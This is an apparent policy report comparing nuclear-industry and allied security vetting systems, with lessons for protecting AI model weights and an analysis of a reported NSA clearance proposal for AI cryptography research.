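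The plant, or a screening firm it hires, must carry out six checks before it grants access.

| Check | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Validate the person's Social Security number or, for a foreign national, immigration status |
| Employment | Question employers from the past three years |
| Credit | Review the full credit history, and try to obtain records from abroad if the US history is short |
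| Character | Speak to referees who are not close relatives or housemates |
| Criminal record | Review the FBI's record, using fingerprints |
| Psychology | Give a standard written test, followed by a clinical interview if the scores raise concern or the job is critical |

The person must consent in writing and can correct mistakes in the file. The rules do not require US citizenship, so a foreign engineer who is ineligible for an ordinary clearance can still work unescorted near a US reactor.

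Once granted access, everyone takes part in behavioural observation. Workers learn to recognise conduct that might threaten the plant, pass an exam on it and take a refresher every year. They must report colleagues whose conduct worries them. They must also report their own arrests and court cases, and the plant must review their access the day it receives such a report.

A supervisor reviews each person every year, and the plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For people in critical jobs, such as reactor operators, guards and the staff who administer or secure the plant's computer networks, the plant repeats these checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment every five. Managers must reapprove the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days and remove anyone who no longer needs to go there.

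### Who decides, who pays and how long it takes

A reviewing official at the plant decides whether to grant access, and may not grant it until every check is complete. The NRC forwards fingerprints to the FBI and returns the results to the plant, but it does not normally approve individuals. Its inspectors examine each plant's access programme every three years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010). Plants must also have their programmes audited about every two years by people independent of those who run them.

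A plant that denies someone access must give the person its reasons, allow them to add information and, if asked, arrange an impartial review by managers who were not involved in the decision. The rules do not provide for a hearing before an outside judge, and the person stays out of the plant during the review.

Nuclear companies pay for most of this vetting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) estimated that the looser security and drug-testing rules it proposed in June would save $561 million over 30 years, including $557 million for the industry. The estimate also covers changes to guards' training and physical security, so it does not show what vetting alone costs.

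The rules set no deadline for the whole process, but a nuclear power plant can base its decision only on information collected in the previous 30 days. This suggests the process takes weeks, whereas contractors' staff wait eight months for a Top Secret clearance. If a former employer has not replied within three business days, the plant records this and finds another source.

Plants can approve workers quickly partly because they can rely on each other's checks. They need hundreds of extra workers when they shut down a reactor for refuelling, and many of these workers travel from one plant to the next. Companies record access decisions in a shared database called the Personnel Access Data System. A worker who left in good standing less than a month ago needs little more than an identity check, while one who has been away for three years must go through the full process again.

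A plant that discovers damaging information about a person must, on the same day, tell any other plant where that person has access. Someone refused access by one plant may not enter the protected area of another, even with an escort, without going through the full initial process there.

Some of these workers also need classified information, for example about uranium enrichment or threats to a plant. The NRC gives them ordinary clearances under different names, L (roughly Secret) and Q (roughly Top Secret). Under federal regulations (*10 CFR Part 25*), the licensee applies for the employee's clearance and pays a fee, and the NRC decides whether to grant it. In June, the NRC proposed replacing duplicate parts of its facility clearance rules with references to the manual that other contractors follow.

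### Drug tests and the plan to loosen the rules

Plants test people for drugs and alcohol before granting them access and at random afterward. The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the workforce. In June the NRC proposed halving that rate for most of the plants' own employees and keeping it for operators, guards and a few others. It based the proposal on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees.

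The results also show that people try to cheat when a check is predictable. Attempts to cheat, usually with synthetic urine, account for 25 to 30 per cent of testing violations each year, because donors normally give their samples in private. The NRC wants to let plants use saliva tests in all cases, since a collector can watch the person give the sample.

Other proposals would change the vetting itself. Plants could drop the yearly supervisory review for anyone whose supervisor sees them often enough to judge them, and would no longer repeat credit checks. Plants that joined a government service that automatically reports new arrests could repeat criminal checks less often. Audits of a plant's programme would take place every three years instead of every two.

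These changes were probably not in force by the end of October, when the NRC finalised a separate rule on reactor designs. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under President Trump's order to reform the agency. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the NRC of letting plant owners weaken their defences against terrorists to save money.

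The evidence for loosening the drug tests is better than the evidence for loosening the vetting, because the NRC can count drug test results but not the saboteurs whom credit checks deterred. On vetting, the NRC states only that repeated credit checks have added little in practice, and that criminal checks and colleagues' reports find problems more effectively. This is plausible for a worker who gradually falls into debt or drinking, which colleagues may notice, but less plausible for someone in debt who takes money from a foreign government and behaves normally at work.

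### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department, which makes and maintains American nuclear weapons, created its Human Reliability Program in 2004 by merging two older schemes (Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) sets out the merger). Under the current rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, people need certification if they:

- can reach, guard or transport the largest and most dangerous quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium
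- work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives or selected components
- know the weaknesses in the protection of such shipments
- hold another job that the department has approved for the programme because the holder could do comparable damage

Before nominating another job for the programme, a manager must consider whether tighter controls would make certification unnecessary and, if practicable, adopt those controls instead. The rules do not include the number of people enrolled.

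Everyone in the programme needs both a Q clearance and a separate certification. Officials can refuse certification because of a concern that a clearance adjudicator has already resolved in the person's favour, and they must resolve any doubt against the person.

Certification lasts no more than 12 months. To renew it, a person goes through four reviews:

| Review | What happens each year |
|---|---|
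| Supervisory | The supervisor judges from personal knowledge whether the person is reliable and safe |
| Medical | A doctor examines the person and a psychologist interviews them, with a written test every third year |
| Management | An official weighs the other results and those of random drug and alcohol tests |
| Security | A specialist reads the personnel security file |

Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

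The duties between reviews are intrusive. People in the programme must report any physical or mental condition that needs treatment, and see its medical staff before resuming normal duties after five days of sick leave. They may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before scheduled work with nuclear explosives. They must also report colleagues who seem unreliable. The warning signs listed for supervisors include deceit, repeated money trouble, moodiness and unusual stress. Anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible for the programme.

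A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off these duties at once and bar them, even under escort, from the areas that hold the material. Removal alone is not a reason to cut the person's pay. If the concern remains, the senior federal manager at the site can revoke the certification.

The person then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer at their own expense. At the hearing, they must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification. The judge may not consider evidence that the person has reformed since the decision. Either side can appeal to an under secretary of the department.

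The Human Reliability Program could lapse if the energy secretary does not extend it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule, due to take effect on 13 July unless it drew significant objections, that sets expiry dates for many of its regulations. Most would expire after one year, but the department gave the Human Reliability Program five years because it protects staff, nuclear material and information.

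### A suspected terrorist at six plants

In March 2010 the Yemeni authorities arrested Sharif Mobley, an American, as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. He had worked as a labourer at six American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. According to Security Magazine, Senator Charles Schumer complained that the NRC delegated background checks to others, and he asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

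The inspector general found that Mobley had unescorted access to the plants but no access to their computer systems or protected security information. He worked at the six plants for about 88 weeks, 76 of them at two neighbouring plants in New Jersey. NRC managers told the auditors that they had no evidence he had become radicalised before that last job. If they were right, federal investigators would probably also have cleared him when he was first hired, and the delegation Schumer complained about was not the main weakness.

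That weakness was in behavioural observation. The industry's investigation found that Mobley had told colleagues to look out if a holy war came, and had unusual websites on his personal computer, one showing a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew this, but it emerged only during the investigation after his arrest.

Staff may have stayed silent because of their training. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the observation programme was essentially meant to help staff recognise colleagues who abused drugs or alcohol. Workers learned to look for signs such as shaky hands, tiredness and outbursts of temper, which did not fit a sober, punctual man with violent ideas. The inspector general recommended changes to the training, the shared database and the NRC's screening procedures, but the NRC redacted the details from the public version.

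The failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Mobley also told colleagues that Islam was the only true faith, a view many believers hold of their own religion. Teaching workers to report strong religious opinions would have led to reports on many harmless people and given colleagues a way to harass Muslims. His remark about a holy war was a better reason to report him, because it hinted at violence against his coworkers.

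### Coolant in a generator at San Onofre

In late October 2012, staff at the San Onofre plant in California found engine coolant in the oil system of a backup diesel generator. The operator, Southern California Edison, disclosed this a month later, according to KPBS's *Possible Tampering Found At San Onofre* (2012). Both reactors were already shut down, so the company saw no immediate danger. But the coolant would probably have made the generator fail if the plant had lost power and needed it to help cool the reactor, as HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System* explains.

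Edison tested the equipment, read station logs, interviewed employees and tightened security. Its investigators found evidence of possible tampering but could not confirm it (Security Magazine, *Possible Tampering Reported at the San Onofre Nuclear Plant Generator*, 2012). No culprit appears to have been publicly identified. The coolant may have got into the equipment by accident, so the case is weak evidence that vetting failed.

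The incident is better evidence that vetting does not help much in finding out afterwards what happened. Edison knew who had access, and its employees had all passed the checks, but it could not establish whether anyone had poured the coolant in. An AI company could do better by recording every command that touched its model weights and keeping the records where the people giving the commands could not alter them.

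### What AI companies could borrow

At power plants, the government writes the standard, the employer investigates and decides who gets access, and federal inspectors check the employer. This division of work would suit AI companies well, because they would not have to wait for DCSA to clear their staff and their foreign researchers could take part. A legal duty to vet would also ease the employment-law limits on what a company may ask.

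An AI company has a stronger reason than most plants to be lenient about access, because it may have spent months recruiting a researcher who is hard to replace. Federal inspection would therefore matter more than it does at plants. Three years between inspections seems too long for companies whose staff and systems change so quickly.

The nuclear rules also offer good ways to decide whom to vet. The provision on people who could harm a plant electronically from any location needs only a few changes to cover everyone who could copy or alter a model's weights. Another NRC rule, published by FindLaw, required certain holders of nuclear material to list every job that would let a person steal the material or commit sabotage, including by directing or coercing someone else. At an AI company, that test would cover a chief executive without access to the weights, whom the SL5 draft's sensitivity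 levels could miss.

The Energy Department's practice of tightening controls before adding a job to its programme may be the most useful idea here. In the invented laboratory, 75 interpretability staff needed deep vetting because their code reads the weights. If the company ran their code inside the enclave and released only checked results, they might not need that vetting, which would cut the narrow list from 215 people to 140. Someone would still have to check that the results did not contain pieces of the weights. The NRC applies similar reasoning to some new reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* allows lighter vetting, without psychological assessments, for designs that leave an attacker nothing worth sabotaging.

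Yearly reviews would take little time. If supervisors spent an hour on each of the 670 people on the laboratory's broad list, the total would be about a third of one employee's working year. The reviews would help most with remote workers and contractors, whose managers see little of them. The NRC's argument that a formal review is redundant probably holds for a researcher who works beside their manager every day.

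A duty to report colleagues could also work if the company taught staff to report conduct relevant to theft, such as asking to borrow someone's credentials, copying files without a reason, or hiding contact with a foreign official. Mobley's case shows the risk of training staff to concentrate on a different problem. Companies should exclude political opinions, religious opinions, and criticism of the company from the duty, or staff would soon distrust the system.

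People may be more willing to report a colleague if the consequences are mild at first. AI companies could easily copy the Energy Department's rule that temporary removal is not a reason to cut pay, because a researcher can usually do other work while the company looks into a concern.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear fuel is in some ways easier to secure than AI model weights because it is heavy, radioactive and countable. If someone steals a fuel assembly, staff can see that it is missing, and the police may recover it. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

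Behavioural observation works best when a person deteriorates over weeks or months, giving colleagues time to notice. But a researcher could copy a file in an afternoon, perhaps after years of ordinary conduct. The SL5 draft's data limits and two-person rule address that risk more directly.

A nuclear plant is also on a single site that its operator can fence, whereas an AI company may hold copies of a model in several rented data centres. The SL5 draft includes an escort rule, but such a rule is harder to apply at an AI company. An escort at a nuclear plant can see whether a visitor reaches for a valve, but an escort watching a visitor type commands would need to understand the commands.

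The NRC can impose vetting rules because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence. AI companies need no licence to train a model, so the government has no equivalent permission to attach such rules to. Congress could require vetting by statute without licensing the companies, as it did for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

The difference in staffing is smaller than it first appears. The Energy Department's programme covers people in designated jobs, but power plants take in large numbers of temporary workers, including Mobley. The plants manage this partly by sharing records on people who have already worked in the industry. A fast-growing AI company has a different problem because many of its recruits are new to the field. If its staff doubles in a year, at least half of them have been there for less than a year, too short a time to have had a yearly review. Checking three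 years of employment history for a 25-year-old who has just finished a doctorate would only involve calling a university.

AI companies would benefit from sharing refusals, since a person rejected by one for hiding links to a foreign government could otherwise apply to the next. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a shared list could shut a researcher out of the whole field, whereas a nuclear labourer who loses access can look for similar work on other building sites. Companies that compete for the same people might also be tempted to misuse the list. A review by the company's own managers would not protect staff enough. The Energy Department's use of an administrative judge is a better model, although AI staff should be allowed to show that they have changed.

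AI companies should not adopt most of the nuclear industry's medical rules. An exhausted or drunk technician can cause a disaster by mishandling a warhead, but fatigue does not lead people to steal models. Requiring researchers to disclose every prescription would discourage some from seeking treatment and would do little to find a thief.

Neither nuclear system gives a private employer counterintelligence screening, which is what it would most need against a foreign state. Plants tell the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which maintains the terrorist watch list, whom they admit, but the access rules do not entitle them to search intelligence files for links to foreign services. The Energy Department can require a counterintelligence evaluation for certification because it owns the weapons and already holds the person's security file.

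## The NSA's proposed clearance rule for AI cryptography research

In late 2026 the NSA was considering a clearance rule for AI cryptography research. AI models had begun to find flaws in encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and state secrets private, and the agency wanted a say in who could continue the work. The rule would cover people who search for dangerous knowledge, whereas nuclear operators vet people who work near dangerous material that already exists.

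### What the agency is considering

Reuters described the proposal on 6 December, in a report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told it of three possible measures:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI.
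- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

The sources said the NSA had already shared its proposed rules with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant them as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the story the next day without independently verifying it.

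Nobody has said publicly what counts as "sensitive" work. A narrow definition might cover only attacks on ciphers in everyday use. But many of those ciphers depend on number theory, so a broad definition could cover the work of mathematicians who have no interest in cryptography.

### The pauses and the joint statement

According to sources cited by Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The sources gave no starting date for OpenAI, whose pause The Information reported on 30 November.

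The pauses may be incomplete. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied, and Anthropic published new findings on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic may have finished that research before October, or the pause may cover only some kinds of work.

According to VandeHei, the agency was alarmed because the companies had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

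In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of this. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

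The companies did not mention a pause, clearances or any NSA rules, and they did not name the affected algorithms. But they have already adopted something close to two of the three proposed measures by reporting their findings to the government and restricting what customers can do, so the clearance requirement is the main addition.

OpenAI's public position is unclear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that deciding "who sees what when" in this field was rightly the government's job. But in the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The two positions are compatible only if the government controls who learns of the findings but lets the research continue.

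The government has disclosed little more. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three federal cybersecurity bodies, including the NSA, acknowledged the companies' discoveries on 2 December and said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that one cryptography engineer inferred that the undisclosed attack concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the web uses to set up secure connections. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers may use even for an attack that still needs too much computing power to carry out.

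### A clearance with no government secret

An ordinary clearance lets its holder see government secrets. Under the NSA's proposed rule, researchers would instead be discovering mathematical facts on their company's own computers, without receiving any information from the government.

One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. An ordinary clearance cannot have this effect on a discovery the holder made independently.

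The government has several powers over private information, but none of them obviously supports a general clearance rule.

| Power | What officials can restrict | Limit in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, under Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, produces or controls | A company's independent discovery does not normally qualify |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Inventions in patent applications | A company can avoid it by not seeking a patent |
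| Export controls | Releases of controlled technology to foreign persons | Americans can still do the research, and published information is generally exempt |
| Contract | Whatever the company accepts | The company must agree |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Nuclear weapons data, even if a private person produced it | It does not cover cryptography |

The nuclear law is the closest match, because it can make a private scientist's idea secret as soon as the scientist thinks of it. Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography.

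A contract would be the simplest route. If an AI company agreed to do its code-breaking research for the NSA, the results could become classified and the agency could sponsor clearances for the company's staff. Staff cleared for intelligence material normally sign secrecy agreements that require them to submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. The Supreme Court upheld the CIA's version in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). A researcher who took the clearance would therefore accept limits on publishing that the government might be unable to impose by order.

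### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The NSA had a similar dispute with universities in the 1970s. Until then governments had done most serious cryptography in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. Academic interest in cryptography then grew quickly.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published much of the research on cryptography. Meyer warned that discussing this research at international meetings could break the arms export rules. The NSA said he had acted as a private citizen. Stanford's lawyers advised that Martin Hellman, a tenured professor, should present two papers that autumn in place of Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, the graduate students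 who had worked on them, because the university could defend a professor more easily if the government prosecuted.

In 1978 the government also used the Invention Secrecy Act to order George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep quiet about a cipher device he had tried to patent. It withdrew the order within about two months, after public protests.

That May, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. It did not rule out a review scheme with narrow standards and proper procedural safeguards.

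The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of academics and NSA representatives. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

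Some authors sent in papers, and the NSA apparently objected to few of them. The scheme's weakness became obvious in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox, where Merkle then worked, not to publish his paper on new ciphers. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet, and the government prosecuted nobody.

During the 1990s the argument moved to encryption software. Officials required export licences even for posting some source code online, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in 2000 before the court ruled again.

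The 1981 review resembles the proposed first look more than the clearance rule, since the NSA examined papers and not their authors. A foreign professor could take part on the same terms as an American. A voluntary system could work better now than it did then. Academic cryptographers decided individually whether to cooperate, and any one of them could defeat the system by publishing. Today a few companies control the most capable models, and their executives can decide for all their employees. The companies also want government contracts and goodwill, so they have more reason to agree than a professor did.

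### Time to replace weak ciphers

If someone published a practical way to break a common cipher, criminals could use it long before every bank and hospital had switched to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer, so keeping the details of such an attack secret for now has a clear benefit.

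Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research, according to VandeHei. This is the best argument for clearances specifically, because someone can memorize an attack on a cipher, as they can a training method, and take it out of the company. Vetting the few people who know the attack is therefore more useful than vetting a company's whole research staff.

The argument supports protecting a finding, but it doesn't require stopping the search. Requiring clearances first would stop much of the search, since contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. At that rate, a researcher who applied on 7 December 2026 would get an answer in August 2027, by which time both companies plan to have replaced their own vulnerable systems.

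A long pause would also leave less time to test the replacements. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking ciphers, because the world is still choosing new ones. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and published it before any production system was affected. Under the NSA's proposal, the researchers might have needed clearances for that work, and the agency would have seen the result first.

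### Openness and the first look

Two days before the Reuters report, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, set out a middle position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully so that others have time to respond. But she distinguishes careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself, because people come to trust ciphers that survive open attempts to break them. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

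Her position allows for a first look if it leads to prompt repairs, but it is much harder to reconcile with the pauses or with a rule that stops uncleared experts from studying the problem. Castro (2026) goes further in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, warning that restrictions could leave Americans and their government more exposed to attack.

Secrecy is already causing problems. Officials have not said which algorithms are weak, so Soghoian fears a rushed and expensive replacement of systems that may not all need it. He also understands that the experts who have been briefed, the people best able to correct false rumours, are sworn to secrecy.

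The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it protects American systems but breaks foreign codes. It could use early access to findings to warn companies, or to exploit a flaw until others learned of it. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. A fixed disclosure deadline would reduce the risk, as would sending each finding at the same time to NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards.

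### Foreign researchers and discovery elsewhere

Since only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance, the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. This would harm cryptography more than most fields. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the Advanced Encryption Standard, are Belgian, so a citizenship rule would have barred them from working on it. The US government chose their design through an open international competition and uses it to protect classified information.

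Excluded researchers could continue their work elsewhere. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the work Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within national borders or a few laboratories. The joint statement offers some support for this view, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months. Neither company has said that they found the same ones, which would be stronger evidence.

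Others might still take time to make the same discovery, which would give people time to replace old ciphers. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, secrecy about a finding might protect users for about three months, less than even Anthropic and OpenAI need for their own migration. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months of research to the pause, according to the same source. A competitor that kept working would have used that time to catch up.

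### Constitutional limits

American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop someone from publishing. In 1979 a federal judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A ban on publishing cryptographic research would have a weaker basis, because no comparable statute covers it.

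The proposal might avoid that problem by regulating research instead of publication. Courts have given much less guidance on whether the First Amendment protects the work that comes before a paper. The government could argue that running thousands of AI agents against a cipher is conduct, like operating a laboratory, and that the government may decide who does it. That argument would be weaker against a mathematician working on the same problem by hand.

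The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, so Google can choose to cooperate with the NSA by telling its own researchers not to publish. But the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. Whether the NSA's requests were coercive would depend on what officials said would happen if a company refused, which nobody has disclosed.

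A researcher who left one of these companies for a university might be in much the same position as Hellman in 1977. The former employer could still enforce its confidentiality agreement, and the researcher might lose access to the best American models because of the limits on commercial users. But if the researcher found a new attack independently, perhaps with a foreign model that anyone can download, the government would have to persuade them to keep it secret or ask a court to stop them.

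## British and other allied vetting, and whether clearances carry across borders

A British cryptographer in an AI company's London office could not get the American clearance the NSA is considering, even if they held Britain's highest clearance. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers both there and in San Francisco. An American clearance rule could therefore split teams that work on the same models. Britain's vetting system is more open to foreigners than the American one and covers some jobs that involve no secrets.

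### The British levels

British vetting starts with a check that is not a clearance. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard applies to everyone with access to government assets, including contractors' staff. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work in Britain, recent employment and any criminal convictions they must still disclose. Three main levels of clearance build on this, as the British government's guide *National security vetting* explains:

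- The Counter Terrorist Check is for people who work near public figures at risk or enter certain sensitive sites unescorted. It adds a questionnaire, a full criminal record check and a search of the files of MI5, the domestic security service.
- The Security Check (SC) is for people with regular access to Secret material, and adds a credit check.
- Developed Vetting (DV) is for people with regular access to Top Secret material. It adds a full review of their finances and interviews with them and their referees.

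The Developed Vetting (DV) interview usually lasts about three hours and covers family, money, drug use and general political views, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, an applicant guide published by the agency that does most of the checks.

Britain's SC clearance covers people with regular access to Secret material and others who could do as much damage. DV also covers people with frequent, uncontrolled access to the most dangerous nuclear material. A department could apply the same reasoning to people who can copy a frontier model's weights, whereas an American contractor's employee must need access to classified information to be cleared. But the department responsible for a post decides whether it requires vetting, and no department is responsible for commercial jobs at an AI company, so ministers would have to give one that role.

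Citizenship also matters less in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) sets no general citizenship requirement for clearances, although some government posts are open only to British nationals. Applicants are expected to have lived in Britain for three to ten years, depending on the level, so that officials can check their past, but a shorter stay does not automatically disqualify them. A French researcher who had lived in London for six years would have a reasonable chance of getting SC, while a British researcher who had just returned from a decade in California might find DV harder to get.

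### Sponsors and appeals

As in the United States, people cannot apply for a clearance themselves. They need a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company's security controller, who must confirm that the role requires one. The clearance then belongs to the sponsoring authority. Under Cabinet Office policy, employers should not normally expect applicants for vetted jobs to hold a clearance already. Several of OpenAI's American job advertisements include that expectation.

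A company that will keep Secret or Top Secret material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly known as List X status. A company that will hold no such material but whose staff need clearances can seek Industry Personnel Security Assurance, a lighter Ministry of Defence approval that lets it sponsor those clearances. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), companies can usually bid for defence contracts without any clearance, and the ministry's project team starts the vetting when someone needs access.

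Small firms can get help with clearances from trade bodies. The chief executive of ADS, which represents defence and aerospace companies, said it had gone from managing 200 or 300 clearances a year to more than 7,000 (UK Defence Journal, *British defence industry warns of skills shortages*). MPs also heard that companies without existing defence ties have no fast route to a clearance. Most AI start-ups would be in that position.

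Existing staff who lose a clearance can appeal within their department, and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, chaired by a senior judge. In exceptional circumstances, if a case depends on secret evidence, the panel can let the person request a special advocate, a lawyer who can see the evidence and challenge it for them. The panel can only make recommendations, and job applicants cannot appeal to it.

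### British waiting times

British vetting fell far short of its targets in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the agency completed 7 per cent of Developed Vetting (DV) cases within 95 days that April, and 15 per cent of Counter Terrorist and Security Checks within 25 days that September, against a target of 85 per cent for each. By November it was handling 11,700 DV cases, and renewals were taking an average of 255 days. The investigation examined how quickly the agency worked, not whether its checks identified the right people.

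A recovery programme ended in April 2024. A year later, a minister told Parliament that the agency was completing 98 per cent of the defence industry's SC cases within 25 days and 97 per cent of what appear to be its new DV cases within 95 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025). Even if the other 3 per cent of DV cases took a year each, the average would be no more than about 103 days, compared with 243 for an American contractor's Top Secret clearance. The British figure probably leaves out the baseline check, which the sponsor must finish first, so the gap is somewhat smaller.

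It is hard to tell whether this improvement has lasted. Ministers say the agency still meets its targets, but in April 2026 one refused to give detailed figures, saying they could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)). This is a weak reason when the United States and Australia publish theirs. In October 2025 the MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, complained that constituents had lost job offers because of vetting delays (Westminster Brief's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)). Such cases can occur even if the agency meets its targets, since 2 per cent of a large number of applicants is many people.

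### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada are stricter about citizenship than Britain, and their published times are longer.

| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret level | SC | Negative Vetting 1 | Secret |
| Top Secret level | DV | Negative Vetting 2, or Positive Vetting for the most sensitive material | Top Secret |
| Citizenship | No general requirement | Required, with rare waivers | Required for Top Secret |
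| Time, Secret | 98% within 25 days | Median 70 business days | Standard of 82 business days for simple cases |
| Time, Top Secret | 97% within 95 days | Median 105 business days, or 184 for Positive Vetting | None published for contractors |

The Australian figures come from AGSVA, the government's vetting agency, and cover the year to 26 November 2026. The median Positive Vetting case took 116 business days in the financial year that ended in June. The two periods overlap by about seven months, so cases finished since June must have taken much longer.

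Canada restricted Top Secret clearances to citizens in January 2025, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025). Non-citizens who already had one can keep it for up to five years. For contractors' staff, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Costs and processing times for personnel security screenings* classes a case as complex if the applicant has lived abroad for six months or more during the period under review. The standard processing time for a Secret clearance can then rise from 82 business days to 240, or nearly a year. This would affect many AI researchers, including any Canadian who had recently finished a doctorate at Stanford.

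### What allies accept from each other

Allied governments recognise each other's clearances, but only for limited purposes. The United States and Britain have protected each other's classified information under a general security agreement since 1961. When a cleared British engineer needs to visit an American site or work on a joint project, British officials can confirm the clearance and the Americans can accept it without investigating the engineer again.

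Companies can work across borders in a similar way. According to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?*, the state-owned corporation can sponsor Canadian firms bidding for Pentagon contracts. Their staff receive Canadian clearances and do not join DCSA's queue.

A British clearance still does not count as an American one, because the citizenship rule would apply even if American adjudicators trusted every British decision. American officials also decide which information to release to each country, and they mark some material as closed to all foreign nationals. A researcher with DV can read an American Secret report only if the United States has agreed to share it with Britain.

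Allies sometimes change their vetting to satisfy a partner. In April 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced that it might use polygraphs in more cases, partly to meet international security agreements.

### NATO and AUKUS

NATO relies on its members to vet their own citizens. Canada, for example, issues NATO clearances that are valid for ten years at the Secret level and five at COSMIC Top Secret, the alliance's highest level, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 4*.

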